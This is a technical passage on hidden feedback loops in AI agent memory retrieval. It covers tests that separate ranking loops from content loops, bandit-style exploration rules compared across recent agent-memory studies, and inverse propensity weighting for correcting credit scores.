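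Some methods try to replace the missing information with assumptions. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, treat a table of users' ratings as the sum of their true preferences and the recommender's influence. They assume that the recommender predicts ratings from each user's ratings of similar items, and that users adopt a certain share of its predictions, which then feed into the next round. Under this model, the true preferences can be calculated from a single snapshot of the ratings. The calculation splits the table into patterns of taste that many users share and corrects the strength σ of each pattern:

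$$\sigma^{\text{true}} = -\frac{1}{2\alpha\,\sigma^{\text{obs}}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2(\sigma^{\text{obs}})^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the recommender influences users. With α = 1, an observed strength of 0.1 hardly changes (0.099), while 1 falls to 0.62 and 10 falls to 0.95. The method therefore attributes most of the strength of the most widely shared patterns to the recommender. A final score estimates the share of ratings that the recommender affected.

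The scores were 0.04 and 0.05 for two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender, 0.27 for Netflix, and 0.28 to 0.38 for three MovieLens datasets. Two datasets from the Music Lab experiment scored 0.11 and 0.15. Sinha and colleagues describe the lower-scoring one as free of download counts, but this is probably a mistake. The datasets have 7,149 and 7,192 users, which add up to all 14,341 participants, so they appear to be the two versions of the experiment. Both versions showed download counts to many visitors. The order of the scores still makes sense, because the version that sorted songs by downloads had stronger feedback. But the joke ratings are then the only real data known to be free of feedback, and they may differ from the film ratings in other ways.

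The method also assumes that recommendations leave each user's average rating and each item's overall scale roughly unchanged, and that the recommender's influence is too weak to dominate true preferences. Lock-in violates the last assumption because feedback then dominates. An agent's credit scores usually come from task results rather than comparisons between records, and a content loop adds new records that the model doesn't include. For agents, the method could give at most a rough indication of a mild ranking loop.

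Another approach is to look for a suspicious rise in accuracy. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a website that estimates house prices and retrains on actual sales. When enough buyers and sellers settled on prices close to the estimates, the model's accuracy rose towards 100 percent, because the prices had begun to follow the model. The paper suggests checking whether the people who supply a system's data rely on its predictions. A loop is possible if more than half of them do and they deviate from the predictions by less than the model's typical error. The paper also suggests running a simple baseline model alongside the system. If the baseline keeps getting better although nobody has improved it, there may be a loop.

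In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) give conditions under which a model's errors shrink towards zero or spread out without limit. They call the first a positive feedback loop and the second error amplification. In their simulations, which used linear models and two artificial datasets, errors shrank when the system replaced real outcomes with its exact predictions. Errors grew when it replaced all outcomes with very noisy versions of the predictions, and stayed about the same when it replaced only one in ten with moderately noisy versions.

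For the coding agent, the baseline could be a simple model that predicts the type of repair from the bug report. If the model's accuracy rises, the agent has become more predictable. But this can also happen because the agent has correctly learned to close connections, or because its tasks have become more alike. Rising accuracy is therefore a reason to run further tests, not evidence of harm.

### Tests that isolate a cause

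The test that needs the least compute reruns old queries with the usage scores reset, meaning all the parts of the ranking that depend on past retrievals, such as credit, recall counts and time since last use. The owner copies the store, resets these scores to their starting values in the copy, and compares the new top-k lists with the originals. In the earlier example with credit scores, resetting the credits would put record B back above record A. The test makes no language-model calls, but it doesn't show whether the credit was deserved, and it doesn't remove records that the agent wrote under the influence of the old ranking.

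*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison on a live memory. Its system raises a record's credit when the answer shares words with it, and records near the top of the list gain more. Credit never falls, which makes a ranking loop plausible. On 1,905 questions about long conversations, the retriever without credit found 58.82 percent of the relevant evidence in its top five records. Adding credit raised this by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.96, so it had no clear effect on average. The comparison did not measure how concentrated retrieval became, so a loop could have been present without affecting the result.

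Freezing the scores, the store, or both separates the two loops more completely. The owner runs four copies of the agent on the same tasks: one where the scores update and the store grows, one where only the scores update, one where only the store grows, and one where neither changes. The reasoning follows *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), which points out that there is no feedback loop through the training data if the new data don't depend on the system's decisions. The same point suggests a fifth copy that receives new records written by an agent without memory, since a growing store can fill up with similar records simply because the tasks are similar. If the fifth copy's store becomes as uniform as those the other copies write themselves, imitation of retrieved records is not the cause.

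Running several copies of the agent with different random seeds shows whether chance determines which records dominate. All copies start with the same store and receive the same tasks, so the seeds change only the model's random choices when it writes. If those choices are fixed, the owner can vary the order of the tasks instead. As in Music Lab, the owner should compare the differences between copies with the differences between two random halves of one copy's tasks. The differences between halves show how much variation to expect from sampling alone. This comparison must come before any averaging. Chaney and colleagues ran each simulation with ten seeds and reported the averages, which is sensible for estimating a typical effect but hides how far the runs diverged.

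A few copies may not be enough to detect lock-in. Under the greedy rule in the earlier two-record example, the agent settles on the worse record about 17 percent of the time, so there is a 39 percent chance that none of five copies will do so, and a 16 percent chance that none of ten will. Agreement between copies also doesn't rule out lock-in, because every copy may settle on the same poor repair if the model itself tends to raise time limits.

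An agent has to use a neglected record to find out whether it is any good. The owner can reserve one of the k places for a record chosen at random from those relevant to the task, then compare the results with and without each record. Because the choice is random, a difference in success cannot be due to a record appearing on easier tasks. The main obstacle is the number of tasks required. Detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 80 percent takes about 80 tasks with the record and 80 without. If 20 candidates share the random place, it takes about 1,600 tasks for each to appear 80 times. Testing groups of records that recommend the same strategy is much faster.

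A random-selection baseline can still contain a feedback loop. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) compares a recommender that learns from its own data with one that recommends at random, and only the first makes users' recommendations more alike. But in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) simulated users whose interests changed when they saw an item, and a loop appeared even with random recommendations, though it grew more slowly. For agents, random retrieval likewise removes the ranking loop but can leave the content loop, since the agent may still copy whatever it retrieves. In the same simulations, occasionally resetting users' interests kept the loop within bounds, so a loop may still exist when concentration has levelled off.

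A gentler alternative is to add a small random number to each record's score. Wager and colleagues do this with predictions and then check whether the next period's predictions depend on the noise. Nothing else can produce such a dependence, so the owner doesn't need to know how the feedback travels through the system. If β is the share of an added boost that carries over to the next score, its standard error is approximately

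$$\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_\nu\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ_y is the natural spread of the later scores, σ_ν is the spread of the noise, and n is the number of scores. With σ_y = 0.1, σ_ν = 0.02 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.05, so a carry-over of 15 percent would stand out clearly. The formula assumes independent scores, whereas records compete for the same places, so a real test would need more data. In a content loop, the boost given to record A would show up in how many similar records the agent writes and not in A's own score, so the owner would have to track both.

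Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to about 100,000 historical data points from the search engine, then tested their method on the result. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, but the test did not show whether it could find an unknown loop in a running system.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger intervention, which temporarily replaces a model's predictions with a fixed pattern, switches the pattern at regular intervals, and checks whether the incoming data shift in response. In simulations, the method detected feedback more reliably when each interval was longer. It raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs, even though the significance level was 1 percent. It was also less reliable when the deployed model kept handling some of the cases and had already pushed the system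 into a stable state, because the data then stopped changing. The same problem would affect any test that looks for change in an agent's behaviour. An agent that locked in months ago may have a steady effective number, and the loss will be visible only if the neglected repair is tried.

A comparison with a memoryless copy of the agent should give both agents the same number of attempts and include the best result as well as the average. In the maze experiment, the agent with memory did better on one of these measures and worse on the other. Memory doesn't always make behaviour narrower. According to Du, the simulated villagers of *Generative Agents* became repetitive within 48 simulated hours when the researchers removed the part of the memory that forms reflections.

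Finally, the owner can trace the ancestry of records if the agent saves, with each new record, the identifiers of the records it had just read. In the example of the monthly timeouts, A4, A3 and A2 all lead back to A, so four retrieved records have a single origin. However, the agent may have read a record without using it. Anand and colleagues compare two ways of estimating a record's influence. One measures how many of the record's words appear in the answer, and the other removes the record to see how the answer changes. Removal correlated somewhat more strongly with whether the system had found the right evidence (0.49 against 0.45), but took ten times as long. For ancestry, removal is the better choice, because two repairs can share many words without one having influenced the other.

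The table summarises how to interpret each test. An agent can have both loops at once, and should then show signs of both.

| Test | Sign of a ranking loop | Sign of a content loop | Sign of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off usage scores | Other records take the top places, and retrieval is less concentrated | Many similar records still fill the top places | The same few unrelated records stay on top |
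| Freeze scores or store | Concentration rises only if scores update | Strategies converge only if the agent adds its own records | The results are the same in every copy |
| Vary the seed | Copies favour different original records | Copies favour different strategies, through records they wrote themselves | All copies have the same favourites |
| Fill some places at random | A better record had a low score because the agent rarely tried it | A better record had lost its place to near-copies of another | Neglected records do no better |
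| Remove the memory | Narrowness disappears, and also disappears with similarity search alone | Narrowness disappears, but remains with similarity search alone | The agent is just as narrow |
| Trace ancestry | A few unrelated records get most retrievals | Many retrieved records descend from a few | Retrieved records have many separate origins |

### Why ordinary evaluation misses the problem

A test on an agent's old logs can favour the old retrieval rule even when a new one would fix more bugs. Suppose the old rule chose record A for all 100 timeout bugs, and the test counts a choice as correct if it matches the log. A new rule that chooses A for 20 bugs and B for 80 scores 20 percent. But if A fixes 60 percent of these bugs and B fixes 80 percent, the new rule would fix 76 and the old rule 60. Leaving out the 80 bugs on which the rules disagree doesn't help, because the rules make the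 same choice on the other 20.

An average success rate can also rise while the agent loses a useful ability. Suppose 95 percent of tasks are common and 5 percent are rare. If success on common tasks rises from 70 to 74 percent and success on rare ones falls from 80 to 20 percent, the overall rate rises from 70.5 to 71.3 percent. Reporting results for each kind of task would reveal the loss. But if the agent has always used a weaker repair for a certain kind of bug, its success rate on that kind has never fallen, and breaking down the results will not show that a better repair exists.

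Some benchmarks cannot show a loop. LongMemEval asks only one question per conversation history, so the system discards each store after a single answer, and no retrieval can influence a later one. On this benchmark, Anand and colleagues' adjusted system retrieved 86.60 percent of the relevant context, compared with 86.40 percent for plain similarity search. They interpret this as a sign that their system does no harm on single questions, rather than as a test of its feedback. This interpretation is right, and it applies to any memory that learns from use.

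LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations, or roughly 200 per conversation, so early questions can affect later ones, but only if the evaluator keeps the store between questions. Anand and colleagues did so, working through the questions in order and measuring retrieval for each one before updating the credit scores. If the store is reset after every question, LoCoMo, like LongMemEval, can't detect loops that develop across questions. Even with a shared store, it is better suited to finding ranking loops than content loops, because the evidence for the correct answers comes from the original conversations and not from the agent's earlier work.

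Newer benchmarks are closer to real use. Du describes a shift from testing recall to testing agents over several sessions that also require them to act. On MemoryArena, whose sessions depend on one another, agents completed over 80 percent of tasks with an active memory and about 45 percent with a long context alone. In tasks like these, an early choice can shape later ones, but to detect narrowing, researchers would also have to record which strategies the agents tried and repeat the sequence of sessions several times.

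### A proposed protocol

The measures and tests could be combined into the following protocol. The full protocol is a proposal, but researchers have already run several parts of it on agents.

1. For every task, log the candidate records, their scores, the records that reached the context and the result. Save the ancestry of each new record. If chance affects which records the agent retrieves, save the probabilities too, because later corrections such as propensity weighting need them.
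2. At regular intervals, calculate the effective number of records and of strategies for each kind of task. Re-rank the same queries with usage scores switched off. Anand and colleagues compared retrieval with and without credit, but measured recall instead of concentration.
3. If usage scores make retrieval more concentrated, or if strategies are converging, run the frozen copies with several seeds each. Xiong and colleagues compared fixed and growing stores, and Chen, Chen and colleagues compared repeated runs from the same store. Neither experiment included credit scores.
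4. Add a copy without memory and compare average and best results, as Li, Yang and colleagues did in the maze. Trace the ancestry of the records that dominate. Wang and colleagues traced faulty rules in a similar way.
5. Give some places to neglected records at random. Treat the narrowing as harmful only if these records, or the strategies in them, do better than the favourites on the same kind of task. This step adapts randomised tests of recommenders and prediction systems to agent memory.

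Re-ranking old queries takes almost no computation. Running five copies with different freezing rules and one without memory, each with ten seeds on 200 tasks, takes 12,000 task attempts. It therefore makes sense to re-rank first and run the full set of copies only for kinds of task that look suspicious.

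## Does deliberate exploration in retrieval help?

Under the greedy rule, the coding agent can give up on record B after one unlucky failure, and nothing in the rule makes it try B again. The direct remedy is exploration, in which the agent sometimes retrieves a record without the highest estimated value to learn what that record is worth. Several studies from 2026 report better results with exploration than without it, but the gains are often small or hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Exploring the store also can't find a repair that no record contains.

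### Three rules for trying neglected records

The standard rules for exploration come from research on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In agent memory, each relevant record is a machine, and retrieving it is a play.

The simplest rule is ε-random choice. The agent retrieves the record with the best estimate most of the time, but with probability ε it picks one of the m relevant records at random:

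$$p_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[i = \text{best}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

With two records and ε = 0.1, record B gets 5 percent of the retrievals even while it is behind. If A fixes 60 percent of timeout bugs and B fixes 80 percent, the agent will eventually find that B is better. After that, it still uses A on 5 percent of tasks, which loses 10 repairs per 1,000 tasks. The greedy rule loses at least 24 per 1,000 on average, because it sometimes settles on A permanently. The weakness of ε-random choice is that it treats a record with two trials the same as one with two hundred.

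An upper confidence bound directs the trials towards records with little evidence. The agent retrieves the record with the highest value of

$$\bar r_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where r̄_i is the record's success rate so far, n_i is the number of times the agent has retrieved it, t is the total number of retrievals, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose A has succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and B has failed its only trial. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99 and B scores 0 + 1.74 = 1.74, so B gets a second chance. A record's bonus shrinks with each retrieval and grows slowly while the agent ignores it, so in a fixed store the agent never abandons a record for good.

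Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each record, the agent draws a random success rate from a distribution that reflects the evidence, and it retrieves the record with the highest draw. For results that are either success or failure, the usual distribution is

$$\text{Beta}(1 + \text{successes},\; 1 + \text{failures})$$

In the same situation, B has about an 18 percent chance of the higher draw. If it fails again, its chance on the next task falls to about 8 percent. The agent therefore tries B less often as the evidence against it grows, but never stops entirely.

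### Exploration in recommender systems

In a recommender, trying out an item shows how good it is and can also introduce people to something they didn't know they would like. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied the second benefit at Google. The recommender already picked some items at random, favoring those it rated highly, and the researchers added exploration to its training in three ways. The first rewarded the recommender for spreading its choices over more items. The second multiplied the reward whenever a user enjoyed an item on a topic that was new to them. The third marked these discoveries in the user's history so that later recommendations could follow them up.

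The researchers ran live experiments on a platform with billions of users and tracked how many casual users became core users. They linked this long-term measure to serendipity, meaning recommendations that are both surprising and relevant. The link is a correlation, and a coding agent gains nothing from surprise as such. But the multiplied reward is relevant to memory because an item that the user ignored earned no extra reward, however novel it was. An upper confidence bound, by contrast, adds its bonus to any little-tried record, including one whose few trials went badly.

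An ordinary randomised test can miss much of the value of exploration. If both groups' choices train the same model, whatever the exploring group reveals about new items also improves the control group's recommendations. The difference between the groups then includes all of the downside of exploration but only part of the benefit. Copies of an agent that share one memory store would have the same problem, so a test of exploration needs a separate store for each copy.

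Exploration doesn't necessarily prevent narrowing. Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and showing the item without a click changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The researchers compared choosing items at random, by upper confidence bounds, by Thompson sampling, by the user's true current interest, and by how strongly clicks reinforced each item. All except random choice soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. Of the other four methods, upper confidence bounds changed the user's interests most slowly.

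The bandit rules worked as designed: they found the options that get the most clicks and then used them. If a coding agent's records have fixed success rates, narrowing to the best of them is the goal. Narrowing becomes a problem when retrieval changes what the agent is measuring. For example, an agent that grades its own work might approve repairs more readily once retrieval has made them familiar.

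A little exploration can speed up this kind of narrowing. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the ranking by current interest, the user's interests drifted faster. Without noise, the recommender mostly kept showing the items the user had liked at the start. The noise occasionally brought up an item with stronger reinforcement, which then rose to the top and stayed there. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Similarly, occasional random retrieval could lead a self-grading agent to the records that its grader overrates most.

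Adding new items to the pool helped more, but the effect depended on the selection rule. In runs of 10,000 steps, random choice stopped the drift when the number of new items grew with the square root of time, and upper confidence bounds nearly did. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step to stop it. The two rules that were given the truth about the user drifted at every growth rate.

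The version of upper confidence bounds in this simulation always shows untried items first. Each step adds five new items and has five places to fill, so the algorithm never shows an item twice and avoids narrowing only because it never uses what it has learned. A coding agent would have the same problem if it saved one record per task, retrieved one record per task and always tried untried records first. Agents therefore need a limited exploration bonus and a relevance threshold.

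### Exploration bonuses in agent memory

Anand and colleagues identify the ranking loop explicitly, and their system, MEMOIR, counters it with a small bonus for records with few retrievals. Leaving out the terms for word matching, redundancy and a minor relevance adjustment, a record's score is

$$\text{sim}_i\,(1 + w_i) + 0.05\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+t)}{1+n_i}}$$

where sim_i is the similarity to the question, w_i is the record's credit, n_i is its number of retrievals and t is the number of questions so far. Credit starts near 0 and follows the rule

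$$w_i \leftarrow \min(1,\; w_i + 0.3\,\tau_i d_i)$$

Here τ_i is the share of the record's words that appear in the answer, and d_i is smaller for records further down the list. A record must be retrieved at least four times to reach full credit.

Full credit doubles the similarity term, while the bonus is small. After 200 questions, an unseen record gains about 0.115. If its similarity is 0.8, it scores 0.915 and still ranks below a record with a similarity of 0.5 and full credit, which scores at least 1.0. The bonus grows so slowly that closing this gap would take roughly nine million questions. Between two records that both have a similarity of 0.8, the bonus after 200 questions offsets a credit difference of only 0.14, so it can prevent a slight early lead from growing but can't undo a large one.

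Credit alone had no clear effect on the 1,905 LoCoMo questions. Anand and colleagues also tested versions with the bonus. Without credit or the bonus, the retriever found 58.82 percent of the relevant evidence, and the table shows how many percentage points each version added.

| Version | Gain | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, no bonus | 0.42 | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| Credit and bonus | 1.13 | 0.21 to 2.05 |
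| Credit and bonus, with credit updated only after confident answers | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Credit and bonus, with credit based on the correct answers | 1.84 | 0.52 to 3.16 |

Adding the bonus to credit appears to gain another 0.71 points, but the researchers did not test this difference, so it could be due to chance. They also report no version with the bonus but without credit, which would show whether the bonus works by correcting the credit scores or just by varying which records the agent sees. The gain from the third version was much larger, at 7.17 points, on questions that combine evidence from several places. These questions may benefit most because one of the records they need often looks irrelevant on its own. Credit and the bonus together account for at most 1.84 points of the full system's 11.92-point lead over plain cosine similarity.

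MEMOIR can also waste trials on irrelevant records. If it retrieves an unseen record that contributes nothing to the answer, the record gains no credit and its bonus shrinks. Anand and colleagues say this prevents repeated false promotion, but after 200 questions, one such retrieval lowers the bonus only from 0.115 to 0.081, so an irrelevant record that ranks just high enough to be retrieved might get several trials.

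Counting retrievals separately for each record causes another problem in a content loop. When the coding agent stores A2, a near-copy of A, the new record has no retrievals and so receives the full bonus. If the agent has already tried a different repair once, the old record of that repair receives a smaller bonus. The bonus then favours another copy of the dominant repair. MEMOIR partly avoids this by merging similar records and giving the merged record the highest retrieval count among them. A coding agent could go further and count retrievals per strategy, so that trying A would also reduce the bonus for A2.

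Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, use a much stronger bonus. They rank lessons from earlier attempts by a weighted sum of similarity and

$$u_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\max(n_i, 1)}}$$

where u_i, between 0 and 1, reflects how well tasks went when the agent retrieved the lesson, and N is the total number of retrievals. After 1,000 retrievals, the bonus is 1.18 for a lesson that the agent has retrieved five times and 0.68 for one it has retrieved fifteen times. The difference of 0.50 is half the entire range of u_i, so a lesson needs a very good record to stay ahead of less-used ones. The agent indeed retrieved most lessons about five times. With similarity search alone, it retrieved many of them more than fifteen times.

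The researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on the shopping tasks of WebShop. During training, half of its attempts included retrieved lessons.

| Lessons retrieved by | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 74.7% |
| Similarity | 70.1% |
| Similarity and past usefulness | 69.5% |
| Similarity, past usefulness and bonus | 78.6% |

Memory lowered the success rate without the bonus and raised it with the bonus. The 9.1-point gain from adding the bonus is the largest effect of exploration in these studies and the only one with direct evidence that retrieval became more even. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a standard error of about 5 points, because each figure is an average over three runs and the runs without the bonus varied widely.

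The result also doesn't transfer directly to agents with fixed weights. In RetroAgent, a lesson the agent reads repeatedly shapes the weights, so uneven retrieval may do more lasting damage. Much of the benefit also ended up in the weights. When Zhang and colleagues switched off retrieval after training one version of the full system, its success rate fell only from 78.9 to 76.8 percent.

### Thompson sampling over records

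Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, look at the loop from the side of new records. A new record has no history of success, so a greedy ranking rarely selects it, and it therefore never acquires a history. Their system, U-Mem, works with fixed weights. It describes the usefulness of each record by a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², draws a value ũ_i from it for each task, and ranks the records by

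$$0.9\,\text{sim}_i + 0.1\,\tilde u_i$$

A new record's starting mean comes from the ten most similar records. Its variance combines their uncertainty, how much their estimates differ, and an extra 0.1 that guarantees some exploration.

This exploration also changes scores only slightly. If the neighbouring records are well tested and agree, the new record's draws have a standard deviation of about 0.32, which changes its score by about 0.03. A typical lucky draw can therefore offset a similarity gap of only 0.035. Wu and colleagues' rule mainly reorders records that are almost equally relevant, which keeps the trials sensible but does little to help a better repair whose bug report is worded differently.

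The feedback is more unusual. Whether a task succeeds depends on its difficulty as well as on the retrieved records, so U-Mem attempts each training task with and without those records and uses the difference in results as the reward. If the coding agent would have fixed the bug anyway, record A gets no reward. This removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty, but it takes two attempts per task, and all the retrieved records still share one reward.

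On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, a model without memory answered 37.8 percent correctly. With U-Mem's memory, accuracy was 47.8 percent when the system retrieved by similarity alone, 50.4 percent with MemRL's greedy credit ranking, and 52.4 percent with Thompson sampling. These are averages over five runs, and the standard deviations for the last two methods were about one point, so the 2-point advantage over greedy ranking is fairly clear. Exploration may not explain all of that advantage, because the two methods also differ in how they calculate credit and the value they give new records. A fairer test would keep those parts of U-Mem and replace only the random draw with the mean.

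### Strategies that no record contains

All of these rules select from existing records. If the coding agent's store holds forty records of raising the time limit and none of closing connections, even perfect exploration will only establish which of the forty works best. To find a different repair, the agent has to get the idea from outside the store.

One way to explore is to have the model sometimes work without its memory. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their agent with lessons in every attempt and another with lessons in half of them. The version with lessons in half its attempts succeeded on 75.3 percent of tasks, compared with 72.9 percent for the other. The difference is within the variation between runs, but it fits their view that attempts without lessons keep the agent's behaviour more varied. Attempts without memory won't help if the model itself always prefers to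 raise the limit.

The agent can also find options to explore in its own history, which often contains ones it saw but never tried. Li and colleagues built APEX around this idea to fix the lock-in they had found in Reflexion. APEX keeps a map of intermediate goals, such as finding a lantern, and the goals that must be completed before them. For each goal, it stores the number of attempts, the average reward and how much the reward varied. It then uses Thompson sampling to pick the next goal from those the agent can currently attempt, always putting untried goals first. Every five episodes, in a step called Fork Discovery, a language model reads summaries of the recent episodes, looks for actions that were available but never taken, and adds them to the map as new goals.

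In the maze, APEX consistently reached the room worth 80, which Reflexion never found. It had the highest average score over the last five episodes in all nine text games. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 322 against 314 on Detective to 46 against 19 on Pentari. It also led on all five types of website in WebArena. On Reddit, where written reflections had lowered the success rate, it succeeded on 68.2 percent of tasks, compared with 53.8 percent for the next-best method. When the agents had experience only from other tasks, APEX still led on four of the five types. Its WebArena runs cost $318, compared with $306 for Reflexion and $278 for the agent without memory.

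Li and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time. The table shows average scores over the last five episodes of three games.

| Version | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| No Fork Discovery | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| Upper confidence bound for choosing goals | 59.7 | 43.0 | 12.0 |
| ε-random choice of goals | 48.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| Goals without their prerequisites | 52.1 | 27.0 | 12.0 |

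Without Fork Discovery, the agent still explored among the goals it knew, but its score fell by almost half on Pentari and by more than four fifths on Ztuu. One goal that Fork Discovery added on Pentari was to open a chest the agent had passed before, and the average score then rose from 28 to 43. The way the agent chose among goals also mattered. With ε-random choice, it scored only 1 on Ztuu, even though Fork Discovery was still adding options. These are scores of single games, and the full system's score on Zork1 differs between two of the paper's comparisons (73.0 and 70.2), so only the large differences are informative.

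Li and colleagues acknowledge that APEX can't discover a strategy entirely outside the agent's past experience. A step like Fork Discovery could suggest acting on a warning about open connections that the coding agent had once seen and ignored, but it would find nothing if the agent had never looked at the connections.

In that case, the idea has to come from outside. When U-Mem fails a task that has a checkable answer, it queries a stronger model, then the same model with tools such as a code interpreter, and finally an expert, which in the experiments was an even more capable model. U-Mem then compares the correct solution with its own failed attempt and stores what it should have done differently. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 49.4 percent with help from the first model alone, 52.8 percent when U-Mem consulted the expert on every failure, and 52.4 percent when it did so only for the 23 percent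 of cases that needed it.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a counting problem about people on chairs, in which nobody may have neighbours on both sides. The model failed all five attempts because it instead applied the more familiar rule that forbids any neighbours. Memory systems that relied on the model's own attempts had no correct solution to learn from. U-Mem got one from the stronger model, stored the correction, and solved the problem when it came up again.

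### What a trial can cost

A trial gives the model a record that may be worse than the one it would otherwise have retrieved, and experience-following makes the model likely to imitate it. Adding the trial record to the usual favourites can also cause problems, because extra records can lower accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' tests, accuracy peaked at 52.4 percent with three records from each store and fell to 48.8 percent with ten. The agent may also save the result, in which case a poor exploratory repair that passes a weak check becomes a precedent. An agent could therefore reasonably hold back the results of trials until a stronger test has confirmed them.

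Exploration is worthwhile only if the agent will have enough opportunities to use what it learns. Suppose the agent already knows its favourite's success rate and tries a rival on 80 tasks, roughly the number needed to tell a 60 percent success rate from an 80 percent one. If the rival is worse by 20 percentage points, the agent makes 16 fewer successful repairs during the trial. If the rival is better by 20 points, the agent makes 16 more, and using the rival on 1,000 further tasks of that kind would add another 200. The trial is then worthwhile if the rival has more than a 7 percent chance of being better. With only 50 further tasks, that chance has to exceed 38 percent. Exploration is therefore least able to protect rare kinds of task, which recommender research suggests are most at risk from a loop.

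Delayed feedback makes trials less efficient. If it takes a week to find out whether a repair holds, Thompson sampling gives an untested record the same chance of being retrieved for every similar bug that week, although one or two trials might have revealed a serious fault. With an upper confidence bound, the agent can count each retrieval immediately, so the record's exploration bonus falls before the results arrive.

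More trials reduce the uncertainty in an estimate but do not correct a biased grader. If the agent approves most of its wrong repairs, the estimate converges on the approval rate instead of the true success rate. Anand and colleagues note that their credit rule may reinforce irrelevant evidence when the model is confidently wrong. Exploration therefore needs feedback from outside the agent at least as much as greedy retrieval does.

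For some tasks, even a single failure is too harmful to risk. A failed patch on a test server wastes a few minutes, but a failed change to a live payment database could do far more harm than all the extra repairs from better records could ever make up for. The rules above treat every failure alike. For high-risk tasks, the agent can still explore by trying neglected repairs on copies of the system or on old bugs, and then use only well-tested records on the live system.

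## What can be corrected without exploration?

Every exploratory retrieval risks a failed repair, so an owner may prefer to correct an agent's credit scores using existing results. Statisticians have a standard method for data in which some cases were more likely to be observed than others. It can remove an important error from the scores, but only for records the agent sometimes retrieved.

### Correcting for the mix of tasks

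Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent retrieves a certain record for 90 percent of the easy tasks and 10 percent of the hard ones. With the record, it succeeds on 90 percent of the easy tasks and 30 percent of the hard ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Number | Record retrieved | Successes with the record | Successes divided by propensity |
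|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 405 | 405 / 0.9 = 450 |
| Hard | 500 | 50 | 15 | 15 / 0.1 = 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 420 | 600 |

The record's raw success rate is 420 out of 500, or 84 percent. If the agent had retrieved it for every task, the rate would have been 60 percent. Inverse propensity weighting recovers this lower figure. A propensity is the probability that the agent retrieves a given record for a given task, and the method divides each success by it:

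$$\hat V_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbb{1}[m_i \in S_t]\; r_t}{p_{i,t}}$$

Here n is the number of tasks, r_t is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and p_{i,t} is the propensity of record i for task t. The indicator is 1 if the agent retrieved the record and 0 otherwise. A success on a hard task counts as ten because the agent retrieved the record for only one hard task in ten. The weighted total is 600 out of 1,000, or 60 percent.

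Raw success rates can even rank less useful records above more useful ones. One simulation in *When to Forget* had 70 general records of varying usefulness and 30 specialised ones that were all very useful but came up only on hard tasks. After 10,000 episodes, the correlation between the records' success rates and their true usefulness was −0.33. Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to 0.14, compared with 0.89 in a simulation where difficulty was not a factor.

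The 90 and 10 percent in the example are valid propensities only if retrieval within each group of tasks is unrelated to the chance of success. If the agent retrieved the record for the 50 hard tasks it suited best, weighting would wrongly credit the record with similar results on the other 450. To estimate the record's own contribution, the owner also has to compare the weighted rate with the success rate without the record, weighted in the same way.

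Small propensities make the estimate unstable. Its standard error in the example is about 4 percentage points. If the agent had retrieved the record for only 1 percent of hard tasks, it would have about five such retrievals, and each success among them would raise the estimate by 10 points. The standard error would then be 12 points. The usual remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, the standard error would fall to 3 points, but the estimate would average 48 percent instead of 60 because the hard tasks would get too little weight.

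### Records that were never retrieved

Weighting fails when a propensity is zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate for a new rule then leaves out exactly the reward expected from choices the old rule never made. In the earlier case, the old rule always chose A, and the new rule would choose B for 80 of 100 timeout bugs and A for the other 20. The new rule would be expected to fix 76 bugs, 64 with B and 12 with A, but the weighted estimate is only 12. Collecting more data under the old rule doesn't help, and neither does clipping, because there are no results for B to weight.

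Strict top-k retrieval is deterministic, so each record's propensity for a given task is either 0 or 1. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports that, on questions about long conversations, the retriever never returned 54 percent of the memories needed for the answers on LongMemEval and 67 percent on LoCoMo. A memory that is never retrieved has an estimated usefulness near zero, just like a worthless one. Estimates of this kind selected needed memories for deletion about as often as random choice would.

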